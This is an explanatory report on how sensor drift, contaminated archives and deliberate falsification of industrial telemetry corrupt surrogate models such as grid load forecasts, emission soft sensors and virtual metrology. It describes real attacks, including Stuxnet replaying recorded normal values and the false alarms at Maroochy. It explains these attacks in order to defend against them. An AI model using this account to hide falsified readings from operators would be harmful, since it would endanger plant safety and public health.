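# Poisoning risks for surrogate models trained on industrial telemetry

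## Industrial surrogate models and the data they learn from

Power grids, process plants and chip factories depend on sensors that report voltages, temperatures, pressures and gas flows around the clock. These readings, called telemetry, travel automatically to the systems that monitor and store them. Operators have long used telemetry to watch a process, and engineers have used it to reconstruct faults. Companies now also fit predictive models to it, and their staff use the predictions to prevent overloads, tune machines and report a plant's pollution.

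A surrogate model is a fast learned model that stands in for something slower or more expensive, such as a detailed simulation, a laboratory measurement or the plant itself. To build one, engineers collect past cases, each pairing a set of readings $x_i$ with a recorded outcome $y_i$. They then search for the parameters $\theta$ that bring the model's estimates $f_\theta(x_i)$ as close as possible to those outcomes:

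$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The sum runs over records and does not include the true state of the plant. If the meter behind $y$ read 5% high throughout, the parameters that minimize the sum reproduce that error. The error stays in the model until someone refits it on better data.

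### Three models in daily use

Alliander, the largest operator of local electricity grids in the Netherlands, forecasts the load on its network with OpenSTEF, an open-source package that it started. LF Energy's *OpenSTEF Delivers Operational Forecasts at Hundreds of Grid Locations for Alliander* (2022), a case study from the foundation that now hosts the project, describes automated forecasts from hours to days ahead. Much of the Dutch grid has no room for new connections, so Alliander uses the forecasts to get more capacity out of its existing cables. LF Energy's *The Value of Open Source Short-term Energy Forecasting* (2025) lists several uses. Staff look for overloads one or two days ahead so that they can call on customers with flexible contracts, and they offer spare capacity at particular hours to companies that charge electric cars. Alliander also sends day-ahead forecasts to TenneT,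 the transmission operator. Where measurements do not arrive in real time, it feeds forecasts into a model of cable loading instead.

The training data are fairly ordinary. *Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts* (Reeze, van Es and Schilders, 2026) describes fitting a separate model for each grid asset to past load, weather, calendar and price data. One such model, described in *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026), is trained on three months of load measurements from the node it forecasts. It then uses two weeks of history to predict each quarter-hour of the next day.

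Like Alliander, Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, builds its own load forecast partly from archived grid measurements (Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting*). Its planners use the forecast to simulate each planned outage months or years ahead and check that the grid would survive the loss of one more component. They approve or decline the outage based on the result.

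The most important quantities in a process plant are often the hardest to measure. Plants frequently cannot measure quality, concentration or yield continuously, as *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) explains, and laboratory results may take hours or days. A soft sensor is a model that estimates such a quantity from instruments that do report continuously. Some of the clearest public records of soft sensors in service concern exhaust gas from power station turbines, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to approve them. EPA's *Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring System Installed on Unit 2* grants a June 2008 petition from Great River Energy to monitor nitrogen oxides from a 176 MW gas turbine in Minnesota with a model instead of a gas analyser. The same approach covers eight turbine units at one Texas station, according to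 EPA's *Updated Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*. The system at a plant in Dearborn, Michigan, which EPA reviewed after a 2005 petition, is a neural network that estimates nitrogen oxide emissions from turbine sensor readings.

Chip factories have the same problem on a larger scale. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory builds its chips, passes through a long sequence of machines, and factories physically measure only a sample of wafers after each step. Virtual metrology estimates the measurement for the rest. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which has several Samsung co-authors, lists the usual inputs as machine readings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, the spectrum of light emitted during processing, and labels for the machine, chamber and batch. The output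 is a number such as film thickness or etch depth. The Korean chipmaker SK hynix adopted a commercial virtual metrology system, Panoptes VM, in December 2022. By February 2024 the system had made virtual measurements on more than 50 million wafers, and SK hynix (2024) credited it with a 29% improvement in process variability. The company later extended it from thin-film deposition to etching, as reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI-based Virtual Metrology solution, Panoptes VM 2.0*, and SK hynix (2026) was still publishing research on data from the production lines.

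All of these are telemetry-trained surrogates, models fitted to recorded sensor data from a real grid, plant or factory. A physics-emulating surrogate is instead trained on the outputs of a physics simulation or numerical solver. The right answer for each training case is then known, but Kok and colleagues caution that the data are usually a simplified version of reality.

### From sensor to fitted model

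A sensor reading passes through many systems before it becomes part of a model. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance sorts industrial systems into the levels of the Purdue model, a long-standing map of plant networks that runs from the field devices at level 0 to the business networks at levels 4 and 5.

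**The sensor (level 0).** The technicians who install, calibrate or replace an instrument can change what it reports, and so can wear. The normal safeguard is periodic calibration against a reference. For soft sensors that predict emissions, EPA (2016) also requires the operator to have an ongoing procedure for evaluating the sensors before it will complete certification. Some instruments were never able to record the full quantity. Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection*, found that some meters at Alliander's larger substations register only the size of the current, so whether the station was consuming or exporting power has to be worked out afterwards.

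**The controller (level 1).** Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units collect the sensor's signal, regulate the local process and pass the value upwards. Control engineers and the equipment supplier can change the configuration of these devices, including the scaling that converts a raw signal into degrees or bar. A change to the scaling affects every later value from that instrument. Sites normally guard against mistakes with change-control procedures and, where the plant has one, a second instrument for comparison. A soft sensor's output often has no second instrument to check it against, because the soft sensor was built to make up for the lack of a direct measurement.

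**The supervisory system (level 2).** Readings reach the control room through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system on a grid or a distributed control system in a plant. System administrators and software vendors can change how the system handles readings, and network faults can lose them. Bouman and colleagues treat a run of identical load measurements as the usual sign of a communication error. The checks at this level are alarm limits, the operators' judgement and, at some sites, an anomaly detector, which is a model of normal operation that raises an alarm when readings depart from it. These checks were designed to protect the equipment, not to test whether readings are suitable for training a model, so a reading can pass all of them and still be a poor training example.

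**The historian (level 3).** The historian is the database in which a site archives its telemetry, and it supplies most of the data a surrogate learns from. Database administrators can change stored values, and so can any engineer, program or outside supplier with write permission. Legitimate changes are routine. For example, Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, sometimes revises its record of past demand for reasons such as poor incoming grid data, and it publishes a separate file each time, which is listed in its *Operational demand data*. Models fitted before and after such a revision would learn from different data. The usual checks are access permissions and change logs, and CISA and its partners want owners to know where training data are stored and who, including vendors, can view or modify them. A change log is a first step towards provenance, a verifiable record of where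 data came from and of every change since.

Before a model is fitted, a script extracts and cleans the archived data. The script is usually written by a data scientist and often runs outside the control network, and anyone who can edit it can change the training data without altering any stored readings. Gordo's *Dataset configuration and data preprocessing*, the manual for an open-source modelling toolkit, describes a typical sequence. The software fetches the data between a start and an end time, averages it to a chosen resolution, fills short gaps by interpolation, drops periods that the user has marked as bad, and removes rows that fail a filter along with some of their neighbours. Practice differs on missing data. In virtual metrology, many researchers discard wafers with missing values, according to *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), though one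 team that filled in the values reported better accuracy.

Cleaning must also catch correct readings that would make misleading training examples. When a cable fails, Alliander reroutes power, and one substation temporarily carries part of another's load. The meter readings are accurate but don't reflect the station's normal demand. Alliander's specialists used to mark these episodes by hand, which was very slow and, according to Bouman and colleagues, left a high percentage of labelling errors. With their automatic filter, about 90% of the estimates of minimum and maximum load were within 10% of the correct value. Kok and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an operator steps in to prevent an overload and the archive shows a load that stayed under the limit. Unless someone estimates what the load would have been without the intervention and corrects the record, the model may stop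 predicting overloads "until they start happening in practice".

The **training window** is the stretch of archived data on which engineers fit or refit the model. A data scientist chooses it, or it follows a schedule. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) distinguishes periodic refitting, for example every day or week, from refitting triggered by a warning sign, such as a sustained rise in the residuals (the differences between the measured values and the model's estimates). Automatic checks on the data can run before refitting. OpenSTEF's manual page *Reliability and Fallback* gives the example of a substation meter frozen at its last value, where records keep arriving and no error appears: "A model trained on this stale data learns a false pattern." The software therefore checks for signals that have stopped changing and for windows with too many missing values, and leaves the response to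 the operator's own code.

After fitting, engineers usually test the model on data held back from training, as Debnath and colleagues did to choose among their forecasting methods. The held-back data normally come from the same archive, so a bias that runs through the whole record will make the model look more accurate than it is. Kok and colleagues point out that a model trained on a biased meter's readings may perform worse after the company corrects the meter.

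**The fitted model.** Anyone who can install a new version, whether company staff or a supplier, can change every prediction at once. Checks at this last step vary considerably between industries. EPA requires a daily pass/fail test in which a soft sensor must give consistent outputs for known inputs, and EPA (2018) refused a generating company's request for an exemption. That test would catch a damaged or altered model, but not one that had learned the wrong relationship from the beginning, which the accuracy test at certification is meant to catch. Grid operators rely more on people. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow et al., 2025) describes control-room staff who adjust day-ahead load forecasts by hand before those forecasts inform which generators run. Chip factories physically measure a sample of wafers, and each measurement tests the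 model again.

### How errors differ in timing and duration

The same false number can do different kinds of damage depending on where it enters. Terminology varies, and the joint guidance includes the phrase "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", but reserving "poisoning" for deliberate acts is clearer.

| Term | What happens | When the error enters | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
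| Poisoning | Someone deliberately falsifies training data so that the resulting model is wrong | Before fitting, at any step up to the training window | Until someone refits the model on sound data |
| Contamination | Training data contain false or mislabelled records, whether or not anyone intended it | Before fitting | Until someone refits the model on sound data |
| Input falsification | Someone alters the readings given to a finished model (the research literature calls this evasion) | At the moment of prediction | As long as false readings remain among the inputs; the parameters do not change |
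| Drift | A sensor's accuracy, or the process itself, changes gradually | Usually after fitting, with no clear starting point | Until someone corrects the sensor or refits the model, and refitting on readings from a faulty sensor can build the error in |

Poisoning is the deliberate form of contamination. False data injection, the insertion of false measurements into the data that a control or monitoring system relies on, misleads the systems that read the values at the time. If the historian archives those values, the injection also contaminates any model later fitted to them.

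The grid model that Kok and colleagues describe illustrates the difference in duration. Suppose a meter gives wrong load figures for one day and nobody corrects the archive. The bad day affects forecasts as an input for two weeks, until it leaves the stretch of history that the model reads before each forecast. If the operator refits every week on the latest three months of data, the day also stays in the training data for three months. The last model trained on it can run for another week after that, so the error can persist for about fourteen weeks. If the operator never refits, the error can persist for as long as the model is in use. One bad day in ninety may barely change the parameters, though, and experiments are needed to determine how much false data does real harm.

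Some models take in new data much faster. Choi and colleagues' virtual metrology system keeps its main model fixed and updates two small correcting components after each wafer, so in their tests every measured value could influence the next prediction. A wrong measurement would affect predictions almost immediately, but only through those two components.

Repairing the archive is not enough in either case. CISA and its partners warn that a trained model may retain otherwise short-lived readings, in statistical form, for much longer. They are concerned about secrecy, because a model could reveal how a plant runs. False records persist in the same way, so deleting one from the historian does not remove its effect from any model already fitted to it.

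## Sensor drift and what retraining does with it

Archived readings can become misleading without anyone tampering with them. Instruments wear out, equipment ages and companies change how they run a plant, and any of these can make last year's data a poor guide to this year's process. The joint guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), from security agencies in the United States and allied countries, describes the resulting loss of model accuracy as natural and expected, and advises operators to update their models regularly. But whether updating helps depends on the cause, and in one common case it does harm.

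A sensor loses calibration when its readings no longer match the quantity it measures. The plant has not changed, so the existing surrogate may still be right, and the remedy is to recalibrate or replace the sensor. Equipment ageing, by contrast, changes the plant itself. If a heat exchanger fouls, the same valve settings deliver less heat, the sensors measure this correctly, and the surrogate needs new data. A deliberate process change, such as a switch to a new raw material, also makes old data obsolete. Engineers can leave out the older records in that case because they know the date of the change, but wear and ageing rarely have a clear beginning.

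The first symptom is usually the same whatever the cause: the residuals grow. Many operators respond by refitting the model on recent data.

### How a faulty meter changes a model

Suppose a surrogate has correctly learned that $y = 2x$. The meter for $y$ then begins to read 5% low, so it records $1.9x$. If $p$ is the share of the training window recorded since the fault began, a least-squares fit gives the slope

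$$\hat{m} = 2(1 - 0.05p)$$

If the $x$ values have the same distribution in both periods, the fitted slope is the average of the true slope and the faulty one, weighted by the number of records from each period. The fitted slope is 1.98 if a fifth of the window comes from the faulty period, and 1.90 if all of it does.

With a 90-day window and a refit every day, the change would go like this:

| Days since the fault began | Share of window affected | Fitted slope | Model compared with the true value | Model compared with the faulty meter |
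|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | correct | 5.3% high |
| 18 | 20% | 1.98 | 1.0% low | 4.2% high |
| 45 | 50% | 1.95 | 2.5% low | 2.6% high |
| 90 | 100% | 1.90 | 5.0% low | no difference |

The model becomes steadily less accurate even as it agrees more closely with the meter. Ordinary validation measures only this agreement, because the held-back test records come from the same meter and period. On day 90 the test would show almost no error. An engineer comparing the old and new models on recent data would find the old one more than 5% off the meter readings and would reasonably, but wrongly, replace it.

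When somebody then repairs the meter, its readings jump back up by about 5%, and a model that had looked perfect is suddenly wrong. Anyone looking only at the residuals could easily conclude that the repair caused the fault.

A fault in the input is less serious. If the meter for $x$ reads 5% low and the meter for $y$ is accurate, refitting gives a slope of about 2.11, which compensates for the low reading. The predictions stay right until a technician recalibrates the meter for $x$.

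### The retraining dilemma

Suppose instead that the meter is accurate and the equipment has aged, so that $y$ really has fallen to $1.9x$. The archive would contain the same numbers as in the drift case, but the refitted slope of 1.90 would be correct. An operator cannot determine from $x$ and $y$ alone whether the meter has drifted or the equipment has aged.

This makes it hard to choose how often to retrain. Suppose a reading changes by 5% at a steady rate over a year, and an operator refits the model every week on the latest 90 days of data. The data are on average about 45 days old, so the model lags the readings by about that long. If ageing equipment caused the change, the model is only about 0.6% out at the end of the year. If a failing meter caused it, the model has absorbed about 4.4 points of the 5% error. An operator who refits once a year on the same 90-day window has the opposite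 problem. With ageing equipment, the model is 5% out just before the refit. With a failing meter, the model stays right until the refit, which then adds the 4.4% error all at once.

A longer window does not solve this problem, because it slows the model's response to real ageing as much as it slows the absorption of faults.

In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, recommend that operators continuously refine their models with new plant data. They also recommend keeping a record of a known good state, setting thresholds for a return to non-AI systems, and training staff to check a model's output against alternative sensors. Alternative sensors are the most useful of these for the retraining problem because a second measurement that does not share the first meter's faults can show whether the meter or the pump is worn, which more data from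 the first meter cannot do.

### Checking calibration while a plant runs

Nuclear power stations have some of the best public evidence on this kind of comparison, because they often have several transmitters measuring the same pressure, level or flow. A transmitter is an instrument that turns a measurement into a signal for the control system. Technicians traditionally calibrate transmitters by hand while the reactor is shut down for refuelling, typically every 18 months. According to a 2021 draft safety evaluation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calibration records show that only about 10% of transmitters need adjusting, so most of this work is unnecessary.

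The alternative, online monitoring, uses readings that the plant's computer already collects. Software averages the readings from each group of transmitters that measure the same quantity and calculates how far each transmitter deviates from that average. Technicians then check the transmitters that deviate by more than a set limit and can leave most of the others alone.

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant on the east coast of England, ran monitoring and manual checks side by side for a time. The two methods agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that the manual check found to be fine, and in about 0.5% it passed one that the manual check found to be bad. Because most of the instruments were sound, monitoring missed a larger share of the bad ones than 0.5%. If 10% of the transmitters needed adjusting, it missed about one in twenty of those, and about two thirds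 of its warnings were unnecessary. This is still a good result, because an unnecessary warning leads only to a check that the plant would previously have made anyway.

The method under review came from Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a Tennessee company that sells it. AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) gives a longer record from Sizewell. Of the 921 transmitters monitored there between 2005 and 2020, monitoring passed 11, or about 1%, that manual calibration found to be bad. AMS compares this with the roughly 5% of transmitters that picked up errors from manual calibration. The comparison somewhat favors monitoring, because it sets faults that monitoring missed against faults that manual calibration introduced, but it does show that a calibration certificate can also be wrong.

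The regulator was mainly concerned that all the transmitters in a group might drift together. The average would then move with them and the drift would go unnoticed, just as the faulty meter in the slope example agrees with a model trained on its own readings. AMS responded with several studies of past calibrations. One study of 1,139 instruments at 18 American plants found that transmitters were as likely to drift up as down, and that those in the same group did not tend to drift together.

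AMS quotes a finding by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, that 12 transmitters at Sizewell passed monitoring but failed the manual check in three early fuel cycles. All 12 failed on the high side, and EPRI suggested that the calibration equipment itself might have been reading slightly high. If so, the error was in the reference and affected every instrument that technicians compared with it.

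As a safeguard, plants that use the method must still calibrate one transmitter from each group by hand at a fixed interval, called a backstop. AMS bases the interval on the chance that a whole group of $n$ transmitters needs adjusting at the same time and in the same direction:

$$P_{CM} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of past checks at which transmitter $i$ needed adjusting. If each transmitter in a pair needed it one time in ten, the result is 0.5%. AMS's formula then multiplies the usual calibration interval by the square of the ratio of the risk the plant will accept to this probability. With an accepted risk of 5%, which AMS uses as an example, an 18-month interval becomes 150 years. AMS does not allow an interval longer than the plant's calibration history, so in a case like this the length of the history sets the backstop and the probability hardly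 matters. This is probably a good thing, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the instruments fail independently, and the backstop is there to catch errors with a shared cause.

The commission approved the method in August 2021, according to the Department of Energy (2023), although each utility still needs an amendment to its own licence. AMS reports approvals for six reactor units and applications for 11 more.

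Most surrogates cannot use the technique directly, because soft sensors rarely have even one other instrument to compare with. Even in a nuclear plant, monitoring tests a transmitter only over the range that the process reaches, so an instrument can match its neighbours in normal operation and still be wrong in an emergency. The regulator requires extra analysis for the rest of the range.

### Two investigations of faulty readings

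The following two cases show how long false or stale readings can go unchallenged, even when people are watching them, though neither involved a learned model.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators had been restarting a unit after maintenance, and part of the job was to fill a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower's level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The night shift filled the tower until the display read 99%, by which time the liquid was already about four feet above the top of that span. The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. Investigators later worked out the true levels:

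| Time | Level on the control room display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The tower overflowed ten minutes after the last of these readings. The transmitter's settings did not match the liquid's density at operating temperature, and Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* says they came from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975.

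The control board operator believed the falling reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. Neither of the transmitter's backups was working. A separate high-level alarm had failed because of worn parts, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. Staff had reported before the restart that the transmitter needed repair, but supervisors postponed the work until afterwards.

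The plant had the data to expose the error. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was also false, since probably nothing was leaving, but the gap of nearly 16,000 barrels a day still meant the tower was filling rapidly. The control system displayed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference. A surrogate fitted to that morning's level readings would have learned that the level falls while the tower fills, and a test on readings from the same transmitter would have seemed to confirm this.

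The second case is the blackout that spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. The regional grid coordinator, MISO, relied on a state estimator, a program that reconciles live measurements with a model of the network. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, found that the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements at about 12:15 p.m. because its model still had a power line in use that was out of service. An analyst corrected this by 1 p.m. but forgot to switch the program's automatic five-minute cycle back on before going to lunch.

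Colleagues discovered the omission at about 2:40 p.m., but the estimator failed again because a second line had gone out of service and nobody had updated its status either. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was running. The system returned to full automatic operation at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade of failures began. While it was down, MISO could not calculate which further failures would overload the grid, so it could not issue the proper warnings.

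At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, the alarm software failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. without alerting the control room. When two servers also failed, the paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed. Neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff relied on their own outdated information and discounted the reports.

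The task force gave more weight to FirstEnergy's computer failures, and to power lines touching overgrown trees, than to the estimator. The estimator's failure was easier to notice than the frozen charts, because the estimator checked its data against the physics of the network and one wrong line status produced an obvious mismatch. MISO lost its best tool for most of the afternoon, but engineers knew that something was wrong. The frozen charts had no such check, and a flat line can look like a quiet grid. A surrogate fitted only to past readings is closer to the charts, unless engineers add a physical check.

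### Why drift and falsification look alike in an archive

According to *AI Data Security*, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model. This rule of thumb is a reasonable first guess, but many innocent changes are abrupt. The guidance's examples of drift include a switch of units from miles to kilometres, which would change every value at once. Recalibrating a meter also produces a sudden step, from wrong values to right ones. And an attacker can falsify data gradually.

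A worn component, a mistyped scaling factor in the controller or a deliberate change to that factor could make the meter read 5% low. All three could leave identical values in the historian, and a model refitted to those values would have a slope of 1.90. Statistical tests can narrow the possibilities, especially where related instruments disagree, but the readings alone can't establish intent. Investigators usually have to look for evidence of it in change logs, calibration certificates and maintenance records.

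Those records are not always good enough. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board found no work history for the level transmitter in the five years before the explosion, and the refinery allowed maintenance staff to close a job in the system even if nobody had done the work.

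## Recorded cases of falsified industrial readings

The level transmitter at Texas City and the frozen charts in Ohio misled people by accident. Courts, governments and security researchers have also published accounts of several cases in which someone deliberately falsified industrial readings. For a model later trained on the plant's data, the immediate damage matters less than how long the false readings lasted and whether they reached the archive.

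### Maroochy Shire, 2000

In early 2000 Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people north of Brisbane, had a new control system for its sewers. A central computer communicated by radio with 142 pumping stations, which sent it alarms and other data. Pumps began failing to run when they should have, some alarms did not arrive, and the computer kept losing contact with stations. Drawing on the court record, Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* traces these faults to Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. Boden had resigned in December 1999, and in January the shire council told him that it would not hire him.

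The central computer received false alarms and messages that wrongly appeared to come from a pumping station, while real alarms went missing. The council's staff and the contractor's engineers relied on those reports and were deceived. The engineer in charge of the district's water and sewage systems later observed that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked the system, but the settings at the stations kept changing.

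The system did not log its radio traffic until the contractor added logging in early February, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). An investigator named Yager then noticed that the corrupting messages seemed to come from station 14. He went to the station, found it working properly, and gave it a new number, so that any later message from "station 14" had to be false. By 16 March the contractor was sure that a person was causing the faults. By the laboratory's count, the investigators spent nearly two months troubleshooting before they considered malice.

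Ten days later a pumping station overflowed and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Police stopped Boden's car on the night of 23 April and found the contractor's equipment inside. Before the attack the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, and it did not return to that level until October. The utility seems to have been reluctant to discuss the matter. Crawford writes in *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that it only told the authorities it suspected a hacker because the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute it for the spill.

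A jury convicted Boden in 2001 on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. According to Queensland Judgments, a database of the state's court decisions, the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but left the sentence unchanged. Abrams and Weiss list this appeal as rejected, which is not quite right. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

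At the trial, Boden's lawyers produced three sets of identical messages that had come from three different addresses on the same day. The prosecution attributed only one set to Boden. The defence replied that if a malfunction or a council employee could have caused the other two, it could also have caused the third. Two engineers testified that maintenance staff had generated the other two sets while trying to repair the damage. The day's traffic therefore contained identical messages from an intruder and from maintenance staff, and it took expert witnesses to tell them apart. Someone cleaning the archive for use as training data a few years later would not have had that help.

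The charges covered 9 February to 23 April. If the council had fitted a model to the latest 90 days of data on the night of the arrest, 75 of those days would have fallen within that period. Most of the readings were probably sound, since the interference came in bursts. But excluding the whole period would have left 15 days of training data, and including it would have meant trusting records that the engineers had misread for weeks.

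### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware built to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an early version that interfered with valves. The malware recorded the plant's normal operating values and replayed them during an attack so that operators would see nothing wrong. In November 2010, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control system security, had reported that a later version fed pre-recorded values to the plant's own control program, so the program received false readings as well as the staff. Langner (2011) notes that Symantec had since confirmed this.

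The antivirus company VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet in mid-2010, when it found malware that spread unusually well. The false readings did not lead to the discovery. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, Symantec's researchers then noticed references in the code to Siemens industrial control software. By then, the worst trouble at Natanz was over.

It is still uncertain how much of the centrifuge trouble at Natanz Stuxnet caused. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, one section of the plant had a major problem that affected at least 11 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges. However, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, also cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put normal failures of this centrifuge at up to 10% a year. Because so many can fail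 normally, a count of broken centrifuges is weak evidence of sabotage.

It is also unclear which of Stuxnet's two methods did the harm. Symantec thinks the valve attack was the original plan, and that the attackers probably abandoned it and changed the centrifuges' speed instead. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* describes how the speed attack also hid itself by switching off the warnings meant to alert operators. That paper, too, leaves open how much damage the attack would cause.

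These accounts rest largely on the code, so they explain what Stuxnet was designed to do but reveal little about what Natanz's archives contain. If the replayed values did enter an archive, they would be hard to filter out, because each was a genuine reading from the right sensor, within the normal range, but recorded earlier. A surrogate fitted to them would learn that centrifuges under attack were running normally.

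### Kyiv, 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The outage lasted a little over an hour and cut the city's electricity consumption at that time of night by about a fifth. About an hour after opening the circuit breakers, the attackers disabled the station's computer so that staff could no longer monitor the equipment. The case often comes up in discussions of deceptive attacks on industry, but public accounts describe a loss of readings and don't mention forged ones.

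Based on logs from the attack, the industrial security company Dragos thinks the attackers planned a subtler deception. They tried to disable four protective relays, which open circuit breakers in dangerous conditions, in a way that operators could not have seen. Staff restoring the power would then have assumed that the relays were protecting them, and the surge might have damaged equipment or injured people. The attempt failed because the commands went to the wrong address, and the actual harm was the outage.

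An archive of that night would contain a correctly recorded loss of load and then a gap, neither of them false. An engineer training a forecasting model would still want to leave the night out, for the same reason Alliander removes the hours when one substation carries another's load.

### Altered operator displays in the United States, 2026

According to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI and six other federal bodies published in April and updated in July, a group linked to Iran had disrupted controllers at American organisations since at least March. The targets included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The intruders altered the data on operators' screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so a system could become unsafe without anyone being notified. The attacks caused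 disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

The agencies learned of the activity partly by working with the victims, whom they do not name. They also do not say which readings were false, how inaccurate they were or how long they stayed on the screens. They attribute the campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group and think its recent escalation is probably a response to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. The number of victims may have grown since. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that in early August dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states disclosed intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian actors.

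Whether a falsified reading affects a surrogate model depends on where the reading was changed. If only the operator's screen was wrong, the historian kept the true reading, and a surrogate trained on it later would be unaffected. If the value was already wrong in the controller, the historian would be wrong too. The agencies found both altered displays and altered controller logic, so either is possible. An affected utility would need to compare its historian data with an independent record, such as meter readings taken by hand, before training on data from those months.

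### Falsification by a site's own staff

Abrams and Weiss call Boden the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the council. People who do work at a site can falsify its readings for much longer, because they usually want the plant to keep running normally. No pumps fail and no sewage spills, so engineers have nothing to investigate. These insiders normally want to deceive a regulator or a manager.

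The companies that owned and managed Berkshire Power, a gas-fired power station in Agawam, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty in federal court in 2016 to tampering with the plant's emissions monitors. The tampering lasted from 2009 into 2011 and made the plant look cleaner than it was. In 2018 a Chinese court convicted 16 people, including a former head of Linfen's environmental protection bureau, of interfering with the city's air-quality monitors. They had tampered with six monitoring stations more than 100 times in total over about a year.

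The Berkshire case involves the same kind of data that a predictive emissions monitor needs, though neither prosecution concerned a learned model. Engineers build this type of soft sensor by fitting it to a gas analyser's past readings. If someone had been adjusting the analyser to read low, the soft sensor would underestimate the turbine's pollution, even after the tampering stopped. The staff then operating it might not know that anything was wrong.

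Two years of tampering would also defeat the normal checks on a new model. A 90-day training window and the held-out test data would both consist entirely of false readings, so the model would pass, like the one refitted to the drifting meter. EPA's accuracy test at certification is a better safeguard if the reference measurements come from equipment that the site's staff do not control.

An outside attack on the same model would probably contaminate far less data. The intruder at one of the Polish sites described below was active in the network for about five hours on the day of the attack, or about 0.2% of a 90-day window. An employee who falsifies readings may contaminate the whole window, even with less skill and no wish to harm the model.

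### MITRE's category for spoofed reports

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used. Its *Unauthorized Message* (2026) includes an entry on false reporting messages. Reporting messages carry telemetry about the state of the equipment and the process. According to the entry, attackers may fake them to make operators think that everything is normal, as in the Stuxnet attack, or to distract operators from the real problem by inventing other errors, as with the false alarms at Maroochy.

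MITRE created the ATT&CK entry *Spoof Reporting Message* in 2020. In April 2026 it gave the entry a new number under a broader heading that also covers false commands, so anyone searching old incident reports has to look for both numbers.

The ATT&CK entry lists only one real case, Maroochy. Similar incidents are classified elsewhere, so counting the cases in one category underestimates how often people falsify readings. The FBI and its partners classified the altered displays of 2026 as "data manipulation", a separate ATT&CK category. Stuxnet is also missing from the entry, probably because it fed false values to a program inside the controller instead of sending false messages between devices.

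The category also has little to do with training data. Its stated purposes are evasion and interference with process control, which both happen as the false message arrives. It lists nine kinds of equipment as targets, including controllers and operator screens but not the historian, although its detection advice mentions false values written to the historian. MITRE covers attacks on machine learning in a separate catalogue, ATLAS, which has an entry for poisoned training data. An attack that reached a surrogate through the historian would belong partly in each catalogue, and a security team trained on only one might record only part of it.

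### Exposure since December 2025

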